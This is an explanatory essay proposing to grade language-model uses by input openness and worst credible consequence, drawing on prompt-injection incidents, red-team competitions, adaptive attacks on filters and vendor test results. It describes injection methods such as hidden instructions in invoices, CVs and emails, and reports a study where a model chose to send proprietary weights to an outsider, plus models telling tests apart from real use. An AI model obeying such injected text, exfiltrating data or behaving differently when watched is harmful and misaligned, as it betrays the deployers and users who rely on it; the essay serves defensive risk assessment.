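# Classifying language model uses by input openness and consequence

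## What does it mean to classify a language model use by its input and its consequences?

Classifying uses of language models means sorting them into grades that tell an organisation how much testing, restriction and supervision each use needs. A language model is a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and writes new text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The best-known models are general-purpose, meaning they can perform many kinds of task (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Their uses need sorting because a hospital, a recruiter and a hobbyist can all build on the same model, and an error that hardly matters to the hobbyist could injure one of the hospital's patients.

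One proposal sorts language model uses by two factors. Input openness is how freely people, including strangers and attackers, can determine what the model reads. Consequence is the worst harm the model's output or action can credibly cause, given what it can reach and who relies on it. No adopted standard appears to grade uses by exactly these two factors, although several schemes are similar.

The grades are meant to make safeguards proportionate, meaning that their burden should rise with the harm they prevent. A safeguard is any measure that restricts the input, limits the action, checks the output or limits the damage. Every safeguard has a drawback, whether it takes staff time, causes delay or blocks useful answers. Having a clerk approve each large bank transfer is justified because it can stop a theft, but having one approve each restaurant suggestion is not.

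### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A chatbot is the simplest arrangement: a person types, the model answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer. Developers can also connect a model to tools, which are ordinary programs such as a search engine, a mailbox or a database. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out. An agent is a language model that calls tools and takes several steps towards a goal without a person dictating each step. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* defines an agent in much the same way, and the central phrase in its definition is "degree of autonomy".

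Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, explain why agents need different security from chatbots. An agent has delegated authority, so a bad output may become an email, a transaction or a database change. An agent also carries memories and unfinished plans from one step to the next, which lets an early error spread. It also works with web pages, support tickets and documents that strangers wrote.

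Reading strangers' text exposes a model to prompt injection, in which someone places text in the model's input so that the model follows that person instead of its operator or user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the mechanism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers join their own instructions and outside content into a single prompt, then treat the response as though a firm boundary separated the two, but no such boundary exists inside the model.

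The title compares prompt injection with an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Engineers fixed that attack with a way of submitting text that guarantees the database will never treat it as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a small unit of text) from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so designers should reduce its likelihood and its damage. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. Even Sublime Security, which sells defences against the attack, admits on its sales page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* that no complete technical solution exists.

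### One model, many uses

The classification applies to a use, meaning one particular deployment of a language model, with its users, data sources, tools and permissions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in a chatbot sealed off from other systems and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

A model's behaviour also changes with how it is deployed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models operating as chatbots. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gives an example of a large shift. The harmful action in the scenario was to send a company's proprietary model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an unauthorised outsider.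 When asked to choose between performing the action and refusing, the model almost always refused. The researchers then kept the facts the same and changed only the closing instruction. The model chose the transfer in all ten sampled responses when asked to state its next action in words, and in all ten when asked to make a tool call. Twenty responses to one scenario is a small sample, but the paper reports the same pattern on average. The multiple-choice result alone would have been misleading about how an agent built on that model would act.

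How dangerous an action is also depends on the circumstances, so nobody can reliably judge the danger from the action alone. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) presents 24 scenarios in which a normally safe action becomes harmful after something changes. In one of them, the cautious step is normally to log a problem and wait for the engineer on call, but after the change the right step is to shut the process down at once. Three automatic checks that saw only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful actions, nine of which were catastrophic. A fourth check, which also received the current state of the system, caught all 24 and raised no false alarms. That check was given the fact that made each action harmful, so its perfect score is an upper limit rather than a forecast of performance in the field.

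Some safeguard developers already work on this assumption. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a filter that scores prompts before they reach the main model and leaves the response to the application. A consumer chatbot and an application in a regulated sector may set different thresholds on the same score, and an application may respond to a high score by blocking the prompt, asking for clarification or calling in a human reviewer.

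### Six example uses

The six uses below range from a narrow office tool to an agent that controls live systems. Real products differ in their details, and changing a use's entry in any column would make it a different use.

| Use | What the model reads | What it puts out | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice sorter | Invoices that suppliers, or people posing as suppliers, email to a company | One of ten fixed labels | Attach the label, which decides where the accounting software sends the invoice |
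| CV-screening tool | The employer's criteria and the applicants' CVs | A score with a short reason | Rank applicants for a recruiter, who decides |
| Symptom-advice chatbot | Whatever patients type | Advice in free text | Reply, nothing else |
| Companion chatbot | Whatever the user types, plus notes on earlier conversations | Open-ended conversation | Reply and store new notes |
| Email agent | All mail that arrives in an employee's inbox | Summaries, drafts and finished messages | Send and forward mail in the employee's name |
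| Coding agent | Source code, error logs, tickets and web pages | Code and commands | Change and run software on production systems, the live ones that customers depend on |

The invoice sorter, which seems the least risky of the six, has a closed output but an open input. Software outside the model can reject anything except the ten labels, so hidden text can't make the sorter send an email or recite a contract. But anyone who knows the company's billing address can send it text.

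SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a real attack of this kind, an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. It contained text, invisible to a human reader, instructing any "LLM" that processed the message to classify it as "benign". The attacker only needed the scanner to give one of its existing answers wrongly. Such attempts are common. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that attacks on the verdicts of security tools account for almost all the prompt injection they have been seeing in the wild. Their sample leans towards email because they work for Sublime Security, an email security company, but it still shows that a fixed list of answers does not keep attackers away.

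The harm a wrong label can do depends on how the label is used. Suppose one of the ten labels is "approved" and the accounting software pays every approved invoice without further checks. Hidden text in an invoice can then trigger a payment, so the sorter has the consequence of a payment system even though it only outputs labels. If the same model sorts the same invoices with the same labels, but each label only selects a folder for a clerk to open, the worst outcome is a late or misfiled bill.

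The CV-screening tool has the same weakness, but a different victim. In David C's illustration, a candidate uses a hidden line in a CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The person who writes the input gains from the output, and an honest applicant bears the loss without ever learning of it.

The two chatbots can only produce words, so they can cause harm only through a person who believes them. Kennesaw State University's *Large Language Model Usage* (2024) proposes judging a use by how likely the user is to act on the answer, how risky that action is, and how much confidence the answer deserves. Someone who finds a restaurant closed and asks for another will probably act on the reply, but can discover that a restaurant is invented by looking it up. A request for a substitute ingredient is similar, but riskier because the person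 will eat the result. The risk is much greater when a patient asks whether chest pain can wait until morning. The scheme fits the companion chatbot less well, because the harm may not come from any single reply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tens of millions of people use companion apps, and a small proportion of them show signs of growing lonelier and socialising less.

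Attackers have already targeted email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers received fake invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from their own chief executives or co-founders. The same messages contained instructions, written in invisible characters, for any email agent to forward the message and its attachment to an address styled as the company's accounts-payable desk. When Sublime Security tried the messages on several models, some left the hidden text out of their output, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and advised reporting it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda also found phishing emails aimed at both human users and AI assistants.

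For agents of this kind, David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between two developers that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads mail from strangers should therefore have no privileged tools. The rule resembles the two-factor scheme because it limits what the model's output can affect according to who wrote the input. Other proposals cover only one of the two factors. The OECD suggests distinguishing agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, and Kennesaw State University asks about actions and confidence, but neither includes who can write what the model reads.

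The coding agent shows why that omission matters. According to David C, the worst case of prompt injection is whatever would happen if an attacker had direct access to the system's tools. For a coding agent, that means a stranger controlling live systems, possibly through instructions in a support ticket.

### Danger, protection and evidence

A label such as "class 3" is meaningless until its makers decide what it measures. It could measure how dangerous a use is, how strong its protection is, or how thoroughly that protection has been tested. People easily confuse these meanings, which is harmful because a high grade is a warning in the first case and a reassurance in the other two.

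The danger of the email agent is that it may send confidential mail to a thief or push a fraudulent invoice towards payment. This danger follows from what the agent reads and what it is allowed to do. Its protection might be a filter that looks for hidden instructions, plus a rule that the employee confirms each forwarded message. The evidence is whatever reason the company has to believe that they work. Trent recommends sending known injection patterns to a test mailbox and confirming that the agent does nothing with them. That is worth doing, but a pass shows only that those patterns failed, and David C warns that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

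Installing the filter doesn't change the worst case, since the email agent can still forward mail and a hidden instruction may get through. Removing the forwarding tool creates a new use with a less severe worst case, so it needs a new grade. An organisation that confuses the two changes will wrongly lower the agent's grade when it installs a filter.

Evidence is probably the hardest of the three to grade. Engineers use the word "assurance" for confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Models also now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so a long record of passed tests may be weaker evidence than it seems.

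### Demanding too little or too much

A classification can fail by requiring too few safeguards. For example, a company might classify its invoice sorter as "low risk" because the output is a label, forgetting that one label triggers a payment.

A classification can also fail by requiring too much caution. If a specialist must approve every label from a sorter that only picks folders, the clerks will go back to sorting by hand, or the specialist will start approving labels without looking. Too much caution can even cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as in the scenario where waiting for the engineer on call was the wrong move. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar dilemma for governments, which risk adopting ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. That dilemma is about the timing of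 policy, but a company classifying its own uses risks much the same two errors.

The deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) pays for excess safeguards and notices the expense at once. When safeguards are too weak, much of the harm falls on patients, applicants and customers, who had no say in the grade. Without outside checks, a deployer will therefore tend to grade its own uses too low. Engineers and regulators of medical devices and secure computer systems have long worked with graded classes that outsiders can check. The questions are whether those classes can support a scale built on input openness and consequence, where the tiers in current AI laws depart from such a scale, and which safeguards each class should require.

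## Why does open input weaken the evidence that a model is safe?

Tests show how a model behaves on the inputs that the testers tried. If the deployer fixes what the model can read, the testers may be able to try every input. If strangers write the input, even extensive testing covers only a tiny part of what could arrive, and some strangers will search for inputs the testers missed. Open input therefore weakens the evidence that a use is safe, even when the worst case stays the same. For example, an email agent has the same tools whether a message comes from the chief executive or a stranger, but its owner has much less reason to expect it to handle the stranger's message properly.

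### Form and source

The form of an input is the kind of content the software accepts. It ranges from fixed choices, through structured fields such as dates and amounts, to free text on one subject and then free text on any subject. The source is whoever writes the content. It may be trusted staff, identified customers, the public, or third parties whose emails, web pages and files the model reads during a task.

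A fixed input format limits how many different inputs can exist and can leave an attacker nowhere to put an instruction. A date field, for example, has no room for "forward this message". This protection depends on ordinary software enforcing the format before the model reads anything, and a "reference number" field that accepts 500 characters is effectively free text. Restricting a chatbot to one subject also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can ignore the restriction. For the symptom-advice chatbot, "free text on one subject" is only a prediction about what most users will type.

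The source of an input matters because different writers have different motives and opportunities. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish ordinary prompt users from adversaries who send many queries and use the responses to refine them. They also list people who control documents the model may later retrieve, and insiders with access to logs, prompts and settings. Researchers call an attack direct when the user types it, and indirect when it is in content the model picks up elsewhere. Indirect attacks can come from almost anywhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry one when an agent operates a web browser.

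No published standard appears to combine form and source into a single scale. The following four grades are one way to do it.

| Grade | What the model reads | Who determines it | What testing can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed | Fixed choices and checked formats, with no room for a sentence | Anyone | Often, the behaviour on every possible input |
| 2. In-house | Free text and documents that the deployer's own staff write | Trusted people whom the deployer can identify | An error rate, if the test sample resembles the real work |
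| 3. User-written | Free text that customers or the public type to the model | The user, who may be hostile | An error rate for ordinary users; for hostile ones, only that certain attacks failed |
| 4. Third-party | Emails, web pages, CVs, tickets and other content from people who are not the users | Potentially any stranger, without the user's knowledge | As for user-written input, but the user may never notice a successful attack |

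A use has the same grade as its most open input. The email agent takes requests from an employee but also reads strangers' mail, so its input is third-party. The invoice sorter, the CV-screening tool and the coding agent also have third-party input, while the two chatbots have user-written input. None of the six example uses falls in the lower two grades, which limits the scale's usefulness here and means that much of the sorting will have to be based on consequence. The grades still show what a redesign could achieve. If suppliers entered their invoices in a web form with checked fields, the sorter's input would become closed.

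The order is debatable in several places. Ranking in-house input below user-written input assumes that staff write their own text. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into a summariser, the input comes from a third party. Identified customers and the anonymous public share a grade, although a bank that knows its customers can trace attacks and so deter some of them. A deployer could reasonably split that grade, though criminals may attack through stolen accounts.

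Measured attack success rates support ranking third-party input above user-written input, though this is the hardest choice in the ranking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which direct attacks, written by the user, had an average success rate of 5.7%, and indirect attacks, planted in third-party content, 27.1%. For attacks that aimed at a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. The argument for the opposite order is that a hostile user sees every reply and can try again at once, whereas someone who plants text in a document may never learn what happened.

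OpenAI's own tests also found that indirect attacks succeed more often than direct ones. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The order might still be wrong for a chatbot without tools that reads only reputable web pages, where the most likely attacker is a user trying to extract forbidden content.

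### What clean tests can prove

A form with five fields and ten options per field can produce 100,000 different inputs. A tester running one input per second could try them all in about 28 hours.

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so an input that passed a test may get a different answer later. Broadwater (2026) sampled identical prompts many times in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* and found that models with similar scores on a conventional test could have substantially different failure rates. If the input is closed, the deployer can avoid this problem by saving one approved answer for each of the 100,000 inputs and looking it up when needed, without running the model.

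Nobody can test a model on every possible free-text input. A text of 100 tokens, about the length of a short email, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, has 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possibilities. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, 10¹⁰⁰ texts would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Testers must therefore sample inputs, and a sample with no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is about 3/*n* when *p* is small, a result called the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, a tester needs about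 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

Even that bound offers only modest assurance. An email agent that reads 1,000 messages a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 will fail about once every ten days.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if repeated outputs are correlated. Thirty thousand light rewordings of the same 50 questions provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate questions.

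A more common problem is that real inputs differ from the test sample. For example, a team might test the symptom-advice chatbot on 30,000 messages in fluent English and find that it answers every one safely. If 5% of patients after launch write in a mixture of English and another language, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice on 1 in 50 of their messages, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the bound of 1 in 10,000, which applies only to patients who write like those in the test. This is less of a problem for in-house input, since a company can sample last year's documents and expect next year's to look similar.

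### When an attacker chooses the input

A failure rate is an average over the inputs that normally arrive, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail. Suppose that only one text in a trillion would make the email agent forward confidential mail. Random testing would almost certainly miss such a text, even in 30,000 properly run trials. An attacker who does find one can send it every day, and the agent may fail every time. The rule of three therefore puts no limit on the failure rate for inputs that an attacker picks.

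This is why security engineers are unimpressed by success rates that most people would consider high. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find one of the 1% of attacks that get through.

If each attack attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

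Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's predictions can differ from measured results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. From the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so additional attempts help less than the formula predicts.

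Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. A deployer who reads only the single-attempt figure on a vendor's page will seriously underestimate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying.

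### What attackers achieved in public competitions

Some of the best evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a red-teaming competition that Gray Swan hosted in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its deployment policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

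Every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. The organisers collected strong attacks from the competition and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single query caused violations in 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and within 10 to 100 queries most agents had failed on nearly all of them. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more robust.

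These were early 2025 models, and the replayed attacks had already succeeded at least once, so the results don't measure the chance that an ordinary email compromises an agent today. A later competition by the same company tested newer models on indirect attacks only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that the participants were not running out of ideas.

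Most scenarios in that competition also required the agent to give the user a final answer that didn't reveal the harmful action it had taken. A deployer that relies on its own records may therefore not know that its agent has been compromised, even after a year without complaints.

The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use. But the attackers could not adapt over several turns with the agent, so the upper bound doesn't cover longer attacks. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

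### Do filters close the gap?

If a filter could remove every hostile instruction before the model read it, third-party input would be little worse than in-house input. Many deployers hope a filter can do this, and developers often support that hope by testing the filter on a fixed set of known attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences of several kinds against attackers who adapt to them. Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of attacks from a standard collection, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. For a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

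Four of the 12 defenses were filters. The adaptive attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject a lot of legitimate mail.

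The automated attacker received each filter's confidence score after every try, which criminals usually don't, so the percentages are hard to apply to a real inbox. But the paper also reports a competition with more than 500 human participants, who had only limited information and feedback. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

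Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most real-world attacks may well be unsophisticated. A filter is therefore worth installing, but it doesn't change the input grade. A design that keeps untrusted text from influencing actions is a better reason to change the classification, because it doesn't rely on recognising an attack.

### The rates in 2026

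AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the documents released with new models that describe how the developer tested them. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attack had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Of the other companies' models compared, the most resistant reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

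Benchmarks of this kind become outdated quickly. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic's figure for the same model was 4.8%, after the company added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic also changed some test conditions, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

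The attacker's strength can matter far more than that. Anthropic also had Gray Swan run an automated attacker against its models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks, and Anthropic reported its results on the same 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. The "probes" are an extra check on what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

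| Model | Original attacker | Original attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the second attacker was stronger. A company that had approved a coding agent based on the lower figure would have had no warning of this increase. The probes helped a lot, but even with them on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1.

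Anthropic is right to call this test highly permissive. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, while a criminal doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. The figures are best read as a measure of how much weakness remains for someone to find.

When a request looks like hacking, Fable 5.1's safeguards pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the Fable 5.1 results, all the stronger attacker's successes came from Opus 4.8's responses, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. So the safeguard against misuse for hacking increased exposure to these attacks. A deployer also can't assume that the model it contracted for is the one processing the input.

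Independent results are generally worse than the developers' own, partly because they cover cheaper models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that an average of 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent, with rates of 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. A company sorting thousands of invoices a day may well pick such a small model to save money. Despite Haiku's low rate, its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so a stranger who fails to take over an agent may still stop it from doing its job.

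### Could falling attack rates make openness matter less?

There are good reasons to think the problem is shrinking. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's September card, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as writing that "Opus 5 is very hard to prompt inject successfully". If each generation resists attacks better than the last, grading uses by their input could soon impose burdens to guard against a danger that has mostly gone. Closing the input also makes systems less useful, since an email agent can do little if it can't read strangers' mail.

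The improvement is real, but the perfect browser score doesn't rule out failures. By the rule of three, 129 scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and that estimate assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will do. In the similar browser test in the September card, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with all safeguards on. However, the testers had developed those attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards.

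The coding results are a stronger reply, because a low attack success rate that rises above 90% when the attacker improves can't justify treating open input as safe. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, so the tests can no longer tell good models from better ones. OpenAI responded by training its own automated attacker. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor profits from alarm about security, but its claim fits the pattern of new attacks working where old ones have stopped.

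*Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, by Chawla, Singh and colleagues, argues that risks from incompetence, such as misinformation, may decline as models improve, while risks from adversaries can persist or even grow. The supporting data are mostly risk ratings by six language models, which human experts only partly checked, so this is more a plausible argument than a measurement. It suggests that better models will help most with in-house input, where the main worry is an honest mistake.

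The best evidence for optimism is probably that Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a successful attack. If those requests were independent trials, the rule of three would put the attack success rate below about 0.11%, even against the stronger attacker. But they came from only 40 scenarios, so they weren't independent, and they weren't a random selection because the safeguards had diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Still, if several outside teams trained attackers directly against a current model and got similar results, it would be reasonable to give input openness less weight.

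How much open input weakens the evidence should depend on the consequence of a successful attack. An attack success rate of 0.1% is probably good enough for an invoice sorter that only picks folders, because a successful attack only misfiles a bill. For a coding agent with access to live systems, the same rate would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 independent attempts.

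## How should the consequences of words and of actions be graded?

The consequence grade of a use measures how bad its worst credible harm would be. It leaves out likelihood because open input makes that very hard to estimate, whereas a deployer can list an agent's tools and work out what a stranger could do with them. Engineers usually combine severity and likelihood. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, for example, define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact.

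A harm counts as credible here if someone who knows the system can describe each step that leads to it, and no step depends on an unrelated coincidence. Without this limit, one could imagine a disaster resulting from any program. For example, a wrong label that triggers a payment is a credible harm, but a misfiled bill that ruins a supplier only because the supplier's bank happens to fail the same week is not.

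### What makes a harm worse

Severity is how badly the worst-affected person is harmed, and reversibility is whether the harm can be undone. Misfiling an invoice is reversible, for example, but sending a confidential email to the wrong person is not. The number of people affected matters more for software than for human staff, because a fault in a model can affect all its users on the same day, while a tired doctor misadvises only their own patients.

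How fast a harm develops matters relative to how fast people can correct it. If a harm takes a week to develop, a deployer can prevent it by checking every day but not by checking every month.

It also matters whether software executes the output or a person only reads it. A reader can refuse to act on a bad output only if they recognise that it is bad. Patients ask a chatbot about symptoms because they don't know the answer, and a recruiter who reads the top 20 CVs never sees the good applicant ranked 200th. A deployer should therefore give read output a lower grade than executed output only if the reader could spot the error in time.

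### Four grades

The grades below are a proposal, not an adopted standard. A use gets the first grade, counting down from 4, whose test it meets.

| Grade | Worst credible harm | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Mass | Severe harm to many people | Could one fault or attack do severe harm to more than about 100 people before anyone stopped it? |
| 3. Severe | Death, lasting injury or an irreplaceable loss | Could a wrong output or action kill someone, injure them permanently or cost them something vital that they can't get back, such as a livelihood? |
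| 2. Moderate | A real loss that people can recover from | Could anyone lose enough money, privacy or opportunity to deserve compensation? |
| 1. Minor | Annoyance and extra work | If every output were wrong for a week, would staff only have to redo some work? |

The threshold of 100 people is arbitrary, and a cautious deployer might prefer ten. Medical device classes are based largely on physical injury. A scale like that would rank the CV-screening tool as harmless, so grades 2 and 3 include other losses too.

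| Use | Grade | Worst credible harm | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice sorter | 1 | Bills end up in the wrong folders | 2 if a label can trigger a payment |
| CV-screening tool | 2 | A good applicant loses a job and never learns why | 3 if most employers in an occupation use the same tool |
| Symptom-advice chatbot | 3 | A patient having a heart attack waits until morning | 4 if a whole country relies on it |
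| Companion chatbot | 3 | A suicidal user receives encouragement instead of help | 2 if it can only choose among replies that clinicians have checked |
| Email agent | 3 | A stranger gains control of the employee's other accounts | 2 if it can only write summaries and drafts |
| Coding agent | 4 | Harmful code reaches every customer at once | 3 or lower if it has no access to production systems |

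The email agent is the hardest to grade. Most office mail would do little damage if it leaked, but an inbox also receives password-reset links, so a stranger who can make the agent forward mail may be able to get into every account registered to that address. That risk justifies grade 3 for a finance director or a doctor. Grade 2 is probably enough for a trainee whose address isn't tied to any important accounts.

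The coding agent's grade depends on who the customers are. It belongs in grade 4 if hospitals run the software, but a failure that only stopped a small shop's sales would be moderate.

### How text alone can cause grave harm

A chatbot without tools can still cause a death if someone acts on what it writes. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive. If the allegation is true, the model needed no access to a pharmacy or a medical record, because the daughter could follow the schedule herself.

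Most of the other lawsuits over chatbots concern suicide or mental illness. Frances and Pierre (2026) count at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, by the end of 2025. They involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten died by suicide. But no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to Moen's review of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026). The record so far consists of a growing number of allegations, some denials, several settlements and a few rulings on preliminary questions.

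The case that has gone furthest concerned a 14-year-old boy who used Character.AI. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That ruling didn't establish that the family's allegations were true, and the case never reached a verdict. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it and several others. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

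In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and become his "suicide coach". OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

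More suits have followed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases consolidated in a San Francisco court, a procedural step that does not determine liability. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over alleged psychosis. In November, parents in North Carolina sued Google over their 13-year-old daughter's months of conversations about suicide with the company's AI. Love's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) links that case to the AI's use in school, so a chatbot may need to be graded as a companion even if it is not sold as one.

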